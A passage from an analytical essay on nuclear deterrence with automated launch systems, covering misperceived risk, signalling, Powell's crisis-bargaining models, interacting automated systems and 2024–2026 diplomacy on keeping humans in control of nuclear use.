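Suppose a state has switched on a system that would order a launch after one serious provocation in ten, and its operators would fail to stop half of those launches. The conditional risk, *q*, is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%, five times the 1% threshold in the earlier illustration. The rival knows both rates but thinks there is only a 10% chance that the system is on. It therefore puts the risk at 0.1 × 5%, or 0.5%, which is below the threshold, and defies the threat.

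The rival's reasoning is sound, but it still faces a 5% risk of disaster. The owner faces the same risk and has gained nothing from it. With the earlier losses of 2 for giving up the dispute and 99 for a disaster, the owner's average loss when the rival defies the threat is 0.05 × 99 + 0.95 × 2, or 6.85. Without the system, the owner would have lost only 2.

Small errors can have the same effect when they are all in the same direction. If the rival thinks there is a 30% chance that the system is on, a 5% chance that it would order a launch, and a 20% chance that its operators would miss the launch, the rival perceives a risk of 0.3%. Each guess is too low by a factor of between two and about three, but the result is too low by a factor of nearly 17.

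The rival would comply if it thought there was at least a 20% chance that the system was on, so the owner might announce that it is. Suppose a state with a live system would always make the announcement, and a state without one would make it half the time. A rival that initially put the chance at 10% should then raise its estimate to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 18%. The perceived risk is then 0.9%, still slightly too low to make the rival comply. The announcement works only if the rival thinks a state without a live system would bluff less than about 44% of the time. Bluffing is easy, as Khrushchev's claim about automatic rockets over Berlin illustrates.

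### A small danger that looks large

A rival can also overestimate the danger. Michael Klare, who writes about arms control, told Responsible Statecraft that Chinese defence officials don't know what their adversaries' unmanned vessels are doing and "have to assume the worst". He thought this would make it harder to control the pace of escalation in a crisis.

The threatener benefits from a rival overestimating the risk only if the rival responds by giving way. The rival will do so only if it believes that giving way would end the danger. If it thinks the machine might fire anyway, perhaps because nobody can reliably switch it off, it may prefer to attack first.

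In the earlier example of Ellsberg's critical risk, the Soviets would strike first if they thought an attack on them was at least 40% likely. Suppose the real chance of a mistaken launch is 0.2% a week, or about 2% over a ten-week crisis, but the Soviets think it is 5% a week. Over ten weeks, their estimate comes to about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰), enough to make striking now look as good as waiting.

A rival would have reason to attack only if it badly misjudged the risk and thought its attack would destroy most of the weapons aimed at it. A secure second-strike capability on the other side would remove that incentive, as in Powell's argument. An automatic system should make the rival still more careful, because an attack might set it off. The danger is greater if the rival thinks it can blind the sensors before they report anything. It is also greater with drones and unmanned ships, which a nervous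 commander can destroy without expecting to start a nuclear war.

### Evidence from games and surveys

No one has observed two governments judging each other's automated weapons in a nuclear crisis. The closest evidence comes from games and surveys, most of which concern conventional forces.

In a RAND wargame on conventional conflict, run for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), players changed how autonomous their systems were to signal resolve, much as Schelling's climber moves closer to the edge. But the speed of the systems also led to escalation the players had not intended. The study suggested that crewed forces may deter better than unmanned ones, and that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, particularly attempts to de-escalate.

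The wargame is evidence that people familiar with military planning find it natural to use autonomy as a signal, but it does little to show whether the signal would work. The other side has to learn how much autonomy the machines have been given, which is easier to arrange in a game than at sea. The report is exploratory, and one game can't show how often machines would cause unwanted escalation.

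Erik Lin-Greenberg ran wargames in which teams had to respond after an enemy shot down one of their aircraft. Teams that lost a drone retaliated less forcefully than teams that lost a crewed plane. Similarly, after Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the deaths it would cause were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

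These results suggest that a rival would be right to see little danger in shooting down a drone, since its owner can choose not to retaliate. They don't show how people would respond to a drone that fires back by itself. A state that replaced the soldiers of a tripwire force with unmanned equipment would no longer risk the deaths that Schelling expected to draw it into war, so it would need another source of risk that the rival could recognise.

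The most controlled test of uncertainty about a rival's AI comes from *Algorithmic Stability*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS. In early 2023, CSIS ran two tabletop exercises with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. They played Green State, which had to protect its ally, Orange State, from a nuclear rival, Purple State. The organisers randomly split the players into two groups. One received an estimate of how far Purple had built AI into its armed forces and government, while the other knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple used it. Purple followed a script that escalated regardless of what the players did, from a crisis over a maritime dispute to limited strikes and then to large conventional attacks on targets that included Green's satellites and early-warning radars.

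The missing information made no statistically significant difference to which tools the players used, how forcefully they first responded, which parts of Purple's network they attacked or how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. In the last round, however, the players who didn't know how Purple used AI chose a more aggressive conventional response. Some argued for escalating to end the conflict. CSIS suggested that a state might test its rival's capabilities to reduce its own uncertainty and so cause escalation that nobody wanted.

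That is the opposite of what a state would want if it hoped uncertainty about its machines would make rivals careful. But the finding is fragile. The organisers made at least six comparisons, so the chance that at least one would look significant by luck could be about a quarter (1 − 0.95⁶). The MPs' survey has the same problem. The players also couldn't change what Purple did, so the game couldn't show whether caution would have helped. CSIS acknowledged that it needed more players, including more from outside the United States.

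Michal Onderco and Madeline Zutt surveyed 85 experts from around the world, and according to Schwartz and Horowitz, a large majority thought that emerging technologies such as AI increase the risk of inadvertent nuclear escalation. The survey was not an experiment, and it recorded only opinions about the risk. Even if the experts are right, a general belief that AI is dangerous raises the perceived *p* as well as the perceived *q*, so it doesn't help a threatener much. Governments may not share the belief, since automation had no clear effect on the British MPs' fear of accidents.

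### How could a state prove that the system is on?

Political scientists who study signalling distinguish cheap talk from costly signals. James Fearon described two kinds of costly signal. A state can sink costs by spending money in advance, or tie its hands by making a commitment that would be damaging to break later. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the idea to AI in 2023 and added other kinds.

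Spending money is a poor way to show that a system is on, because a government could pay for sensors, bunkers and missiles and then leave the system off. A public commitment is a little better, because a leader who says that a machine will fire will look foolish if the rival crosses the line and nothing happens. But he would also look foolish if he had promised to give the order himself and didn't, so adding the machine doesn't necessarily make bluffing more embarrassing.

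Schwartz and Horowitz also suggest demonstrations and private statements. A state could let observers watch its sensors detect a simulated attack and launch an unarmed missile without anyone touching a control. This would give the rival good evidence that the system exists, making a complete bluff harder. The rival still wouldn't know whether the system was on the following week, or whether the operators had kept a way to cancel a real launch. A good demonstration might also help the rival's engineers work out how to defeat the sensors.

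Private disclosure lets the rival back down without publicly admitting that a threat frightened it. But it also puts less of the threatener's public reputation at stake, which makes lying easier. The rival may trust what its spies discover more than what the threatener tells it, so a state might let them find something. However, unlike the respondents in the British surveys, a real prime minister would probably hear only that the intelligence agencies had moderate confidence in a source who might be a plant.

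An inspection would give much better evidence if it covered the software that actually controls the system. Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the program and use it later to check that nobody had changed the program. But the owner could connect a different computer after they left, and the inspection would reveal a good deal about a system that the rival would like to disable. CSIS has called for states to start discussing "open algorithms" as a new subject for arms control. CNAS (2022) found that weapons already in wide military use tend to be hard to regulate, and automated defensive weapons have been in service since the 1980s.

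A state could probably convince its rival more easily that a system can't fire than that it might. If the state removes the warheads from its missiles and stores them elsewhere, inspectors can check this without reading any code, and no software setting can put the warheads back. Inspectors would still have to rule out hidden warheads, which is difficult in a large arsenal.

Several other proposals would mainly help a rival that overestimates the risk. Horowitz suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 agreement under which the American and Soviet navies tried to avoid dangerous encounters at sea. Governments would exchange information about military systems that rely on machine learning. Davidovic and Regan (2023), in *AI Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War*, call for rigorous testing throughout a weapon's life. According to Reichberg (2022), they also argued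 for publishing the test criteria, so that other states can see they will not lose out by being equally careful. A rival that saw good criteria might worry less about accidents, but it still would not know from them whether the owner meant to use the system in a crisis.

A state can also use its own aircraft and satellites to judge the risk, but doing so can increase that risk. The CSIS players chose to do this while recognising that Purple's warning systems might wrongly classify the extra surveillance as preparation for an attack. They also worried that attacking Purple's communications would leave its algorithms working from outdated information.

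### Is it better to be vague?

Schwartz and Horowitz think a state might deliberately leave its rival unsure whether the system is on, much as the United States avoids saying whether it would fight for Taiwan. The state would then have less reputation to lose, and the rival might still worry that the state had done something reckless.

But uncertainty does not by itself raise the perceived risk. If a rival thinks *q* is equally likely to be zero or 4%, and it goes by averages, it will behave as if it knew the risk was 2%. Vagueness helps the threatener if the rival particularly dislikes unknown odds, as the MPs may have done. It also helps if the real risk is too small to deter anyone, because some rivals will guess too high. A state whose real risk is 5% gains more from being believed than from being vague.

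A state benefits from being vague about its risk only while that risk is hard to verify. Suppose states could prove how much risk they ran, and that some ran a risk of 5%, others 2% and others 0.5%. The states at 5% would publish theirs, because a higher risk deters more. A rival would then know that any silent state was at 2% or less, so the states at 2% would publish too, and the rival would know that the remaining states were at 0.5%. Economists call this unravelling. It doesn't happen here because the risk is so hard to prove, and because a state with a dangerous system may keep quiet to protect it from sabotage.

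Johnson argues for clarity using Schelling's roulette box, which gives an enemy who understands it no reason to test the owner's nerve. Backing down may also do less damage to reputation, because the contest is less obviously one of courage. But the argument assumes that the owner has communicated clearly and that the enemy believes him, which is difficult when the setting can be changed. *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* likewise states that the target has to understand the threat and believe that the threatener will hold back if the target complies.

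Johnson concludes that the dangers of using such threats in AI-enabled warfare outweigh any likely bargaining advantage. He expects machines to speed up a crisis until leaders have no time for subtle signals, such as showing that they are determined but will hold fire for now. He also points to the bias Jervis described, which could lead a government to dismiss the chance that a machine would escape its owner's control. Johnson admits that his argument, like Schelling's, is mostly deductive, but it is still a good reason to doubt that a state could rely on its rival to read the risk correctly while the danger was rising.

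A threatener can be clear about what would trigger the risk and still be vague about its size. If the rival doesn't know which acts would set off the machine, it may set it off by mistake, and that danger doesn't reward restraint. Schelling's climber can see which way is down without knowing how slippery the slope is. Similarly, a state could announce exactly what would trigger its system and let inspectors watch the warheads go back into storage after the rival withdrew, without saying whether the odds were 2% or 5%. The rival would then know how to avoid the danger and how to end it. But it still wouldn't give way if it guessed that the odds were only 0.5%.

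## What happens when both rivals leave something to chance?

The calculations so far gave only one side a dangerous system, but its rival can build one too. Suppose two states claim the same island, and each switches on a system with a 5% chance of causing a disaster if the other refuses to withdraw. When only one state had such a system, it had an advantage because only its rival could end the danger. Now each can wait for the other to withdraw, and the systems don't determine which will. If neither withdraws and the systems work independently, the chance of disaster is 1 − (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂). With both risks at 5%, that is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75%.

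Having the more dangerous system doesn't help a state either, because both states face the joint risk. If one system carries a risk of 8% and the other 2%, the joint risk is about 9.8%. Background risks combine in the same way. Two states that each run a yearly risk of 1% face a joint risk of 45% over thirty years, compared with 26% if only one state ran that risk, even if they never quarrel.

### An auction in risk

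When both rivals leave something to chance, which one gives way depends on how much danger each will accept. Powell argued in 1985 that there was nothing to leave to chance, but he later built several games about this. By 2003, in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (Powell 2003), he thought that research on accidents and command systems had done much to show how events could really go out of control.

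He defined a state's resolve as the largest risk of a nuclear strike that it would run in order to prevail, which is much the same idea as Ellsberg's critical risk. If winning is worth *w*, submitting costs *s* and disaster costs *d*, then

resolve = (*w* + *s*) ÷ (*w* + *d*)

If *w* is 1 and *d* is 99, resolve is 1% when submitting causes no loss, as in the earlier illustration, and 2% when the loss from submitting equals the gain from winning.

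If both states know which of them is more resolute, there is no crisis. The less resolute state gives way at once, because holding out would mean running some risk and losing anyway. Crises happen when each state thinks it may be the more resolute one. Powell compares a crisis to an auction in which states bid levels of risk and the loser also bears the risk it bid. If one state will stay until the danger reaches 3% and the other until 4%, the crisis ends at 3%, and both have run that risk. *The dynamics of nuclear brinkmanship*, a chapter of Powell's 1990 book, describes states raising their bids by choosing among limited military steps that create different amounts of risk.

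The risk a state runs is usually well below its resolve. In Powell's main example, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10% or less, and a state whose own resolve is 10% runs a risk of about 1.5%. It would accept a 10% risk if that guaranteed victory, but running slightly more risk only slightly improves the chance that the other side backs down first. Powell offers these numbers only as an illustration.

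A state's bid also depends on what it believes about its rival, so the more resolute state can lose. A state with a resolve of 10% that believes its rival is a fanatic might leave at 1%, while the rival, with a resolve of 5%, would have held on until 2%. Powell's earlier games, in which the rivals bargain in sequence, had similar results. *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (Powell, 1987) found that the state with the weakest resolve sometimes prevails, and that some states are more likely to escalate against a more resolute opponent. *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Powell, 1988) found that a state can become less likely to win as its resolve grows, and that reducing misperception may destabilise a crisis. The 2003 game suggests one way that less misperception could do this. A state that wrongly thinks its rival is far more resolute will give way early,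 but it may decide to bid if it learns that the contest is close.

A machine that can start a war doesn't change the value of the island or the harm a disaster would do, so in these games it doesn't change which state has more resolve. It could still help its owner by making the owner look more resolute. But if the rival then installs its own machine, the two again look equally resolute, and Powell found that the danger is greatest when it is unclear which state has more resolve.

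The 9.75% figure may overstate the risk the two states would run. Powell reports a result by the economist Barry Nalebuff, who showed that if a crisis becomes dangerous more quickly, states leave it sooner and run the same total risk. Two dangerous systems would then shorten the crisis without making it deadlier. This is a serious objection to simply adding up the risks, but it holds only if leaders have time to leave, and it doesn't apply to background risk, which nobody can escape by conceding.

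### How much force to bring

Military strength plays almost no part in these auctions, even though governments in a crisis worry a great deal about who would win the fighting. *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell, 2015) adds a trade-off between power and risk. Sending more troops makes a state more likely to win if events stay under control, but it also makes events more likely to get out of control.

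The main result is that a challenger uses less force when the defender is likely to have more resolve. According to the abstract of an earlier lecture by Powell, *Nuclear Brinkmanship and Military Power* (Saltzman Institute, 2012), the challenger keeps the crisis stable enough that the defender can't raise the risk beyond what the challenger will accept. Suppose the challenger would accept a risk of up to 3% and the defender up to 6%. In a large invasion, the defender could let the risk rise past 3%, and the challenger would have to leave. If the challenger seizes one hilltop with a few hundred soldiers, the fighting may be too small to create a 3% risk, so the defender can't use its greater resolve to force the challenger out.

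The 2015 paper also formalizes the stability–instability paradox, the idea that fear of nuclear war makes small wars safer to start. If extra force raises the nuclear risk more steeply, very violent conflicts become less likely and less violent ones more likely. Automated systems that respond to heavy fighting would presumably have this effect, so a state that installed one to stop an invasion might face more raids.

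Schram thinks Powell's model explains India's restraint at Kargil in 1999, but not its bolder strike in 2019 or the Soviet Union's crushing of the Hungarian revolution in 1956. In his own model, the danger depends on how long a war lasts, and evenly matched armies fight for longer. If each month of fighting carries a nuclear risk of about 1%, a five-month war between equals has a total risk of nearly 5%, while a one-sided war of two months has a risk of about 2%. A state may therefore use overwhelming force to shorten the war and reduce the nuclear risk.

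Schram lists automated and decentralised launch decisions on either side among the factors that raise the monthly risk. If automation on both sides doubled that risk, the figures would be nearly 10% and 4%. The higher risk may not deter more attacks, because it also makes the defender less willing to fight. Schram finds that greater nuclear instability can even make deterrence fail more often.

### Reacting to each other's reactions

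The formula for joint risk treats the two systems as independent, but each may react to what the other does. Schelling (1958) studied a human version of this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*. A householder with a gun meets an armed burglar at night, and both would be happy if the burglar left. But each may shoot because he fears that the other will, or because he fears that the other fears being shot. Schelling asked whether such fears could multiply a small initial danger even between two rational players who understood their predicament.

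To see what a multiplier would do, suppose each side has a 1% chance of attacking for reasons of its own, and fear adds half the chance it sees of the other attacking. Each side's chance rises to 1.5%, then 1.75%, and settles at 2%. If fear adds nine tenths, it settles at 10%. If a government followed Ellsberg's rule, its chance of attacking would not rise gradually like this, because it would wait until its fear reached its critical risk. But the risk from warning crews and alert procedures can still rise this way, because people who expect an attack are quicker to see one in an ambiguous signal.

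Two automated systems could go through the same process very quickly. Suppose one side's system raises its readiness after a false alarm, the other side's system detects this and does the same, and the fifth reaction is a launch. If the false alarm and each reaction after it have a 50% chance of setting off the next reaction, about 3% of false alarms end in a launch. If the chance is 90%, 59% do. A person who checks each step lowers these chances and slows the sequence down. If the machines respond in two seconds, the sequence would take ten, and the leaders in Nalebuff's model, who protect themselves by quitting early, would not have time to learn that there was a crisis.

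Nobody has observed two nuclear command systems interacting this way. Horowitz says that researchers lack the evidence to judge empirically, because armed forces have only begun to bring AI into the nuclear domain. The nearest parallels are the trading programs of the 2010 flash crash and the unintended escalation in RAND's wargame. Horowitz also expects a slower kind of interaction. States that fear losing a conventional war at machine speed may decide to launch on warning, before any weapon has landed, or to pre-delegate, and either choice would give a rival reason to hurry too. But he also points out that software that recognises a missile launch sooner could give leaders more time to think. That benefit would be lost if the system used the extra time to launch faster instead of leaving it to a person.

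### Does a secure second strike remove the temptation?

Horowitz's main claim is that states confident in their second-strike capability are less likely to automate dangerously. They expect their forces to survive a first strike, so automating to respond faster would gain them little and make their control less reliable. American submarines are very hard to find, and American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear functions. In its 2022 nuclear review, the Pentagon promised to keep a person in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

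Russia fits Horowitz's claim less well. It has thousands of warheads, some of them on submarines, yet in 2018 Putin described an uncrewed nuclear torpedo, now called Poseidon. Horowitz attributes Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons to its conventional weakness, which is different from doubt about its second strike. Perimeter also fits the claim poorly. The Soviet arsenal was enormous in 1985, but its leaders feared they would be dead before they could order its use. Leaders' trust that the order will get through seems to matter as well as the missiles' survival.

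Secure forces also strengthen one motive for automation, because they create the credibility problem that Schelling's threats are meant to solve. A state with secure forces has little reason to automate its retaliation. But if it wants to frighten NATO away from Estonia, it has more reason than a vulnerable state to look for a threat that doesn't depend on its leader's nerve. Horowitz would reply that leaders dislike limiting their own options, and so far the record supports him.

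Confidence can also decline because drones and image-recognition software might let one state track another's mobile missile launchers or submarines. Horowitz doubts that this will work well soon, since a launcher may have moved by the time a missile arrives, and watching the oceans would take a huge number of sensors. But the fear that it will work could be enough to push the tracked state to automate, even if neither state had ever wanted to use automation as a threat.

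### Giving it up together

If the advantage cancels out and the danger adds up, two rivals would both be better off without such systems. Each might still want to be the only one with such a system, which is the usual difficulty with arms control. The temptation is weaker here than with most weapons, because even a sole owner may gain no leverage from a system its rival can't observe.

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* described this as the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI. The understanding rules out a machine that launches by itself, including the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin proposed. It doesn't obviously rule out leaving a launch to an officer in a bunker, giving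 a president one minute to cancel it, or relying on software to alert him that an attack has begun. It doesn't apply to garrisons and dispersed short-range missiles, where the danger comes from people.

Britain and France joined the United States in a similar promise in 2022, in a paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Russia has made no matching pledge. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution calling for exclusive human control over nuclear command systems, and no nuclear-armed state supported it. They objected that the wording was vague and might restrict military development, according to Pravda.ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*. The resolution covered the whole command system, and armed forces already use AI in parts of it, so a state could decline to support it without wanting automatic launch. Arms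 Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the commander of American nuclear forces saying in March that AI was now "integral" to his command's mission.

Washington and Beijing will most likely develop the Lima statement in their new dialogue, which Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start (The Standard, *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*). The two leaders' September summit in Washington produced plans for a line to warn each other of incidents, but no formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The dialogue was due to meet by November (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). Early that month, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue existed and would cover testing advanced models and keeping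 human judgment in command (Sputnik, 2026, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*), but he did not mention nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. A nuclear launch is a major military action, but neither government mentioned it in its published account. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, found that neither had explained how the understanding would work. Citing the South China Morning Post, Pravda.ru reported that American, Chinese and Russian officials discussed human control of nuclear use on the sidelines of the same summit. If they did, it would be Russia's first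 step towards a pledge, but no agreement had followed by the end of November. There is no public evidence that the dialogue itself has covered nuclear command.

Other forums have achieved less. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026, and the treaty review conference that year ended without consensus. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that AI in nuclear systems may nevertheless be an easier subject for cooperation than either AI or nuclear weapons alone. That is plausible, because states would mostly be promising not to do something they don't want to do. But this also limits the promise's value, because the governments most willing to make it are the ones it would constrain least.

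The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) urges turning the principle into something that outsiders can check, and several proposals from 2026 try to do so. Pravda.ru describes one set that would physically separate launch systems from any network that runs analytical AI. Information would reach command centres only through data diodes, which let data pass in one direction, and a person would have to handle it there. Launching would require two people to turn mechanical keys. Inspectors could check a key switch or the absence of a cable much more easily than a program, but they would still have to get inside a rival's command posts, and no nuclear power has offered that.

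Even perfect inspection would confirm only that a person has to act, and that person may just follow the machine's output. Horowitz cites an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people monitored a system with or without a highly reliable automated aid. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events it failed to report, and they followed its advice when their training and other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it. Two officers with mechanical keys could make the same mistake if a warning system wrongly showed that missiles were on the way.
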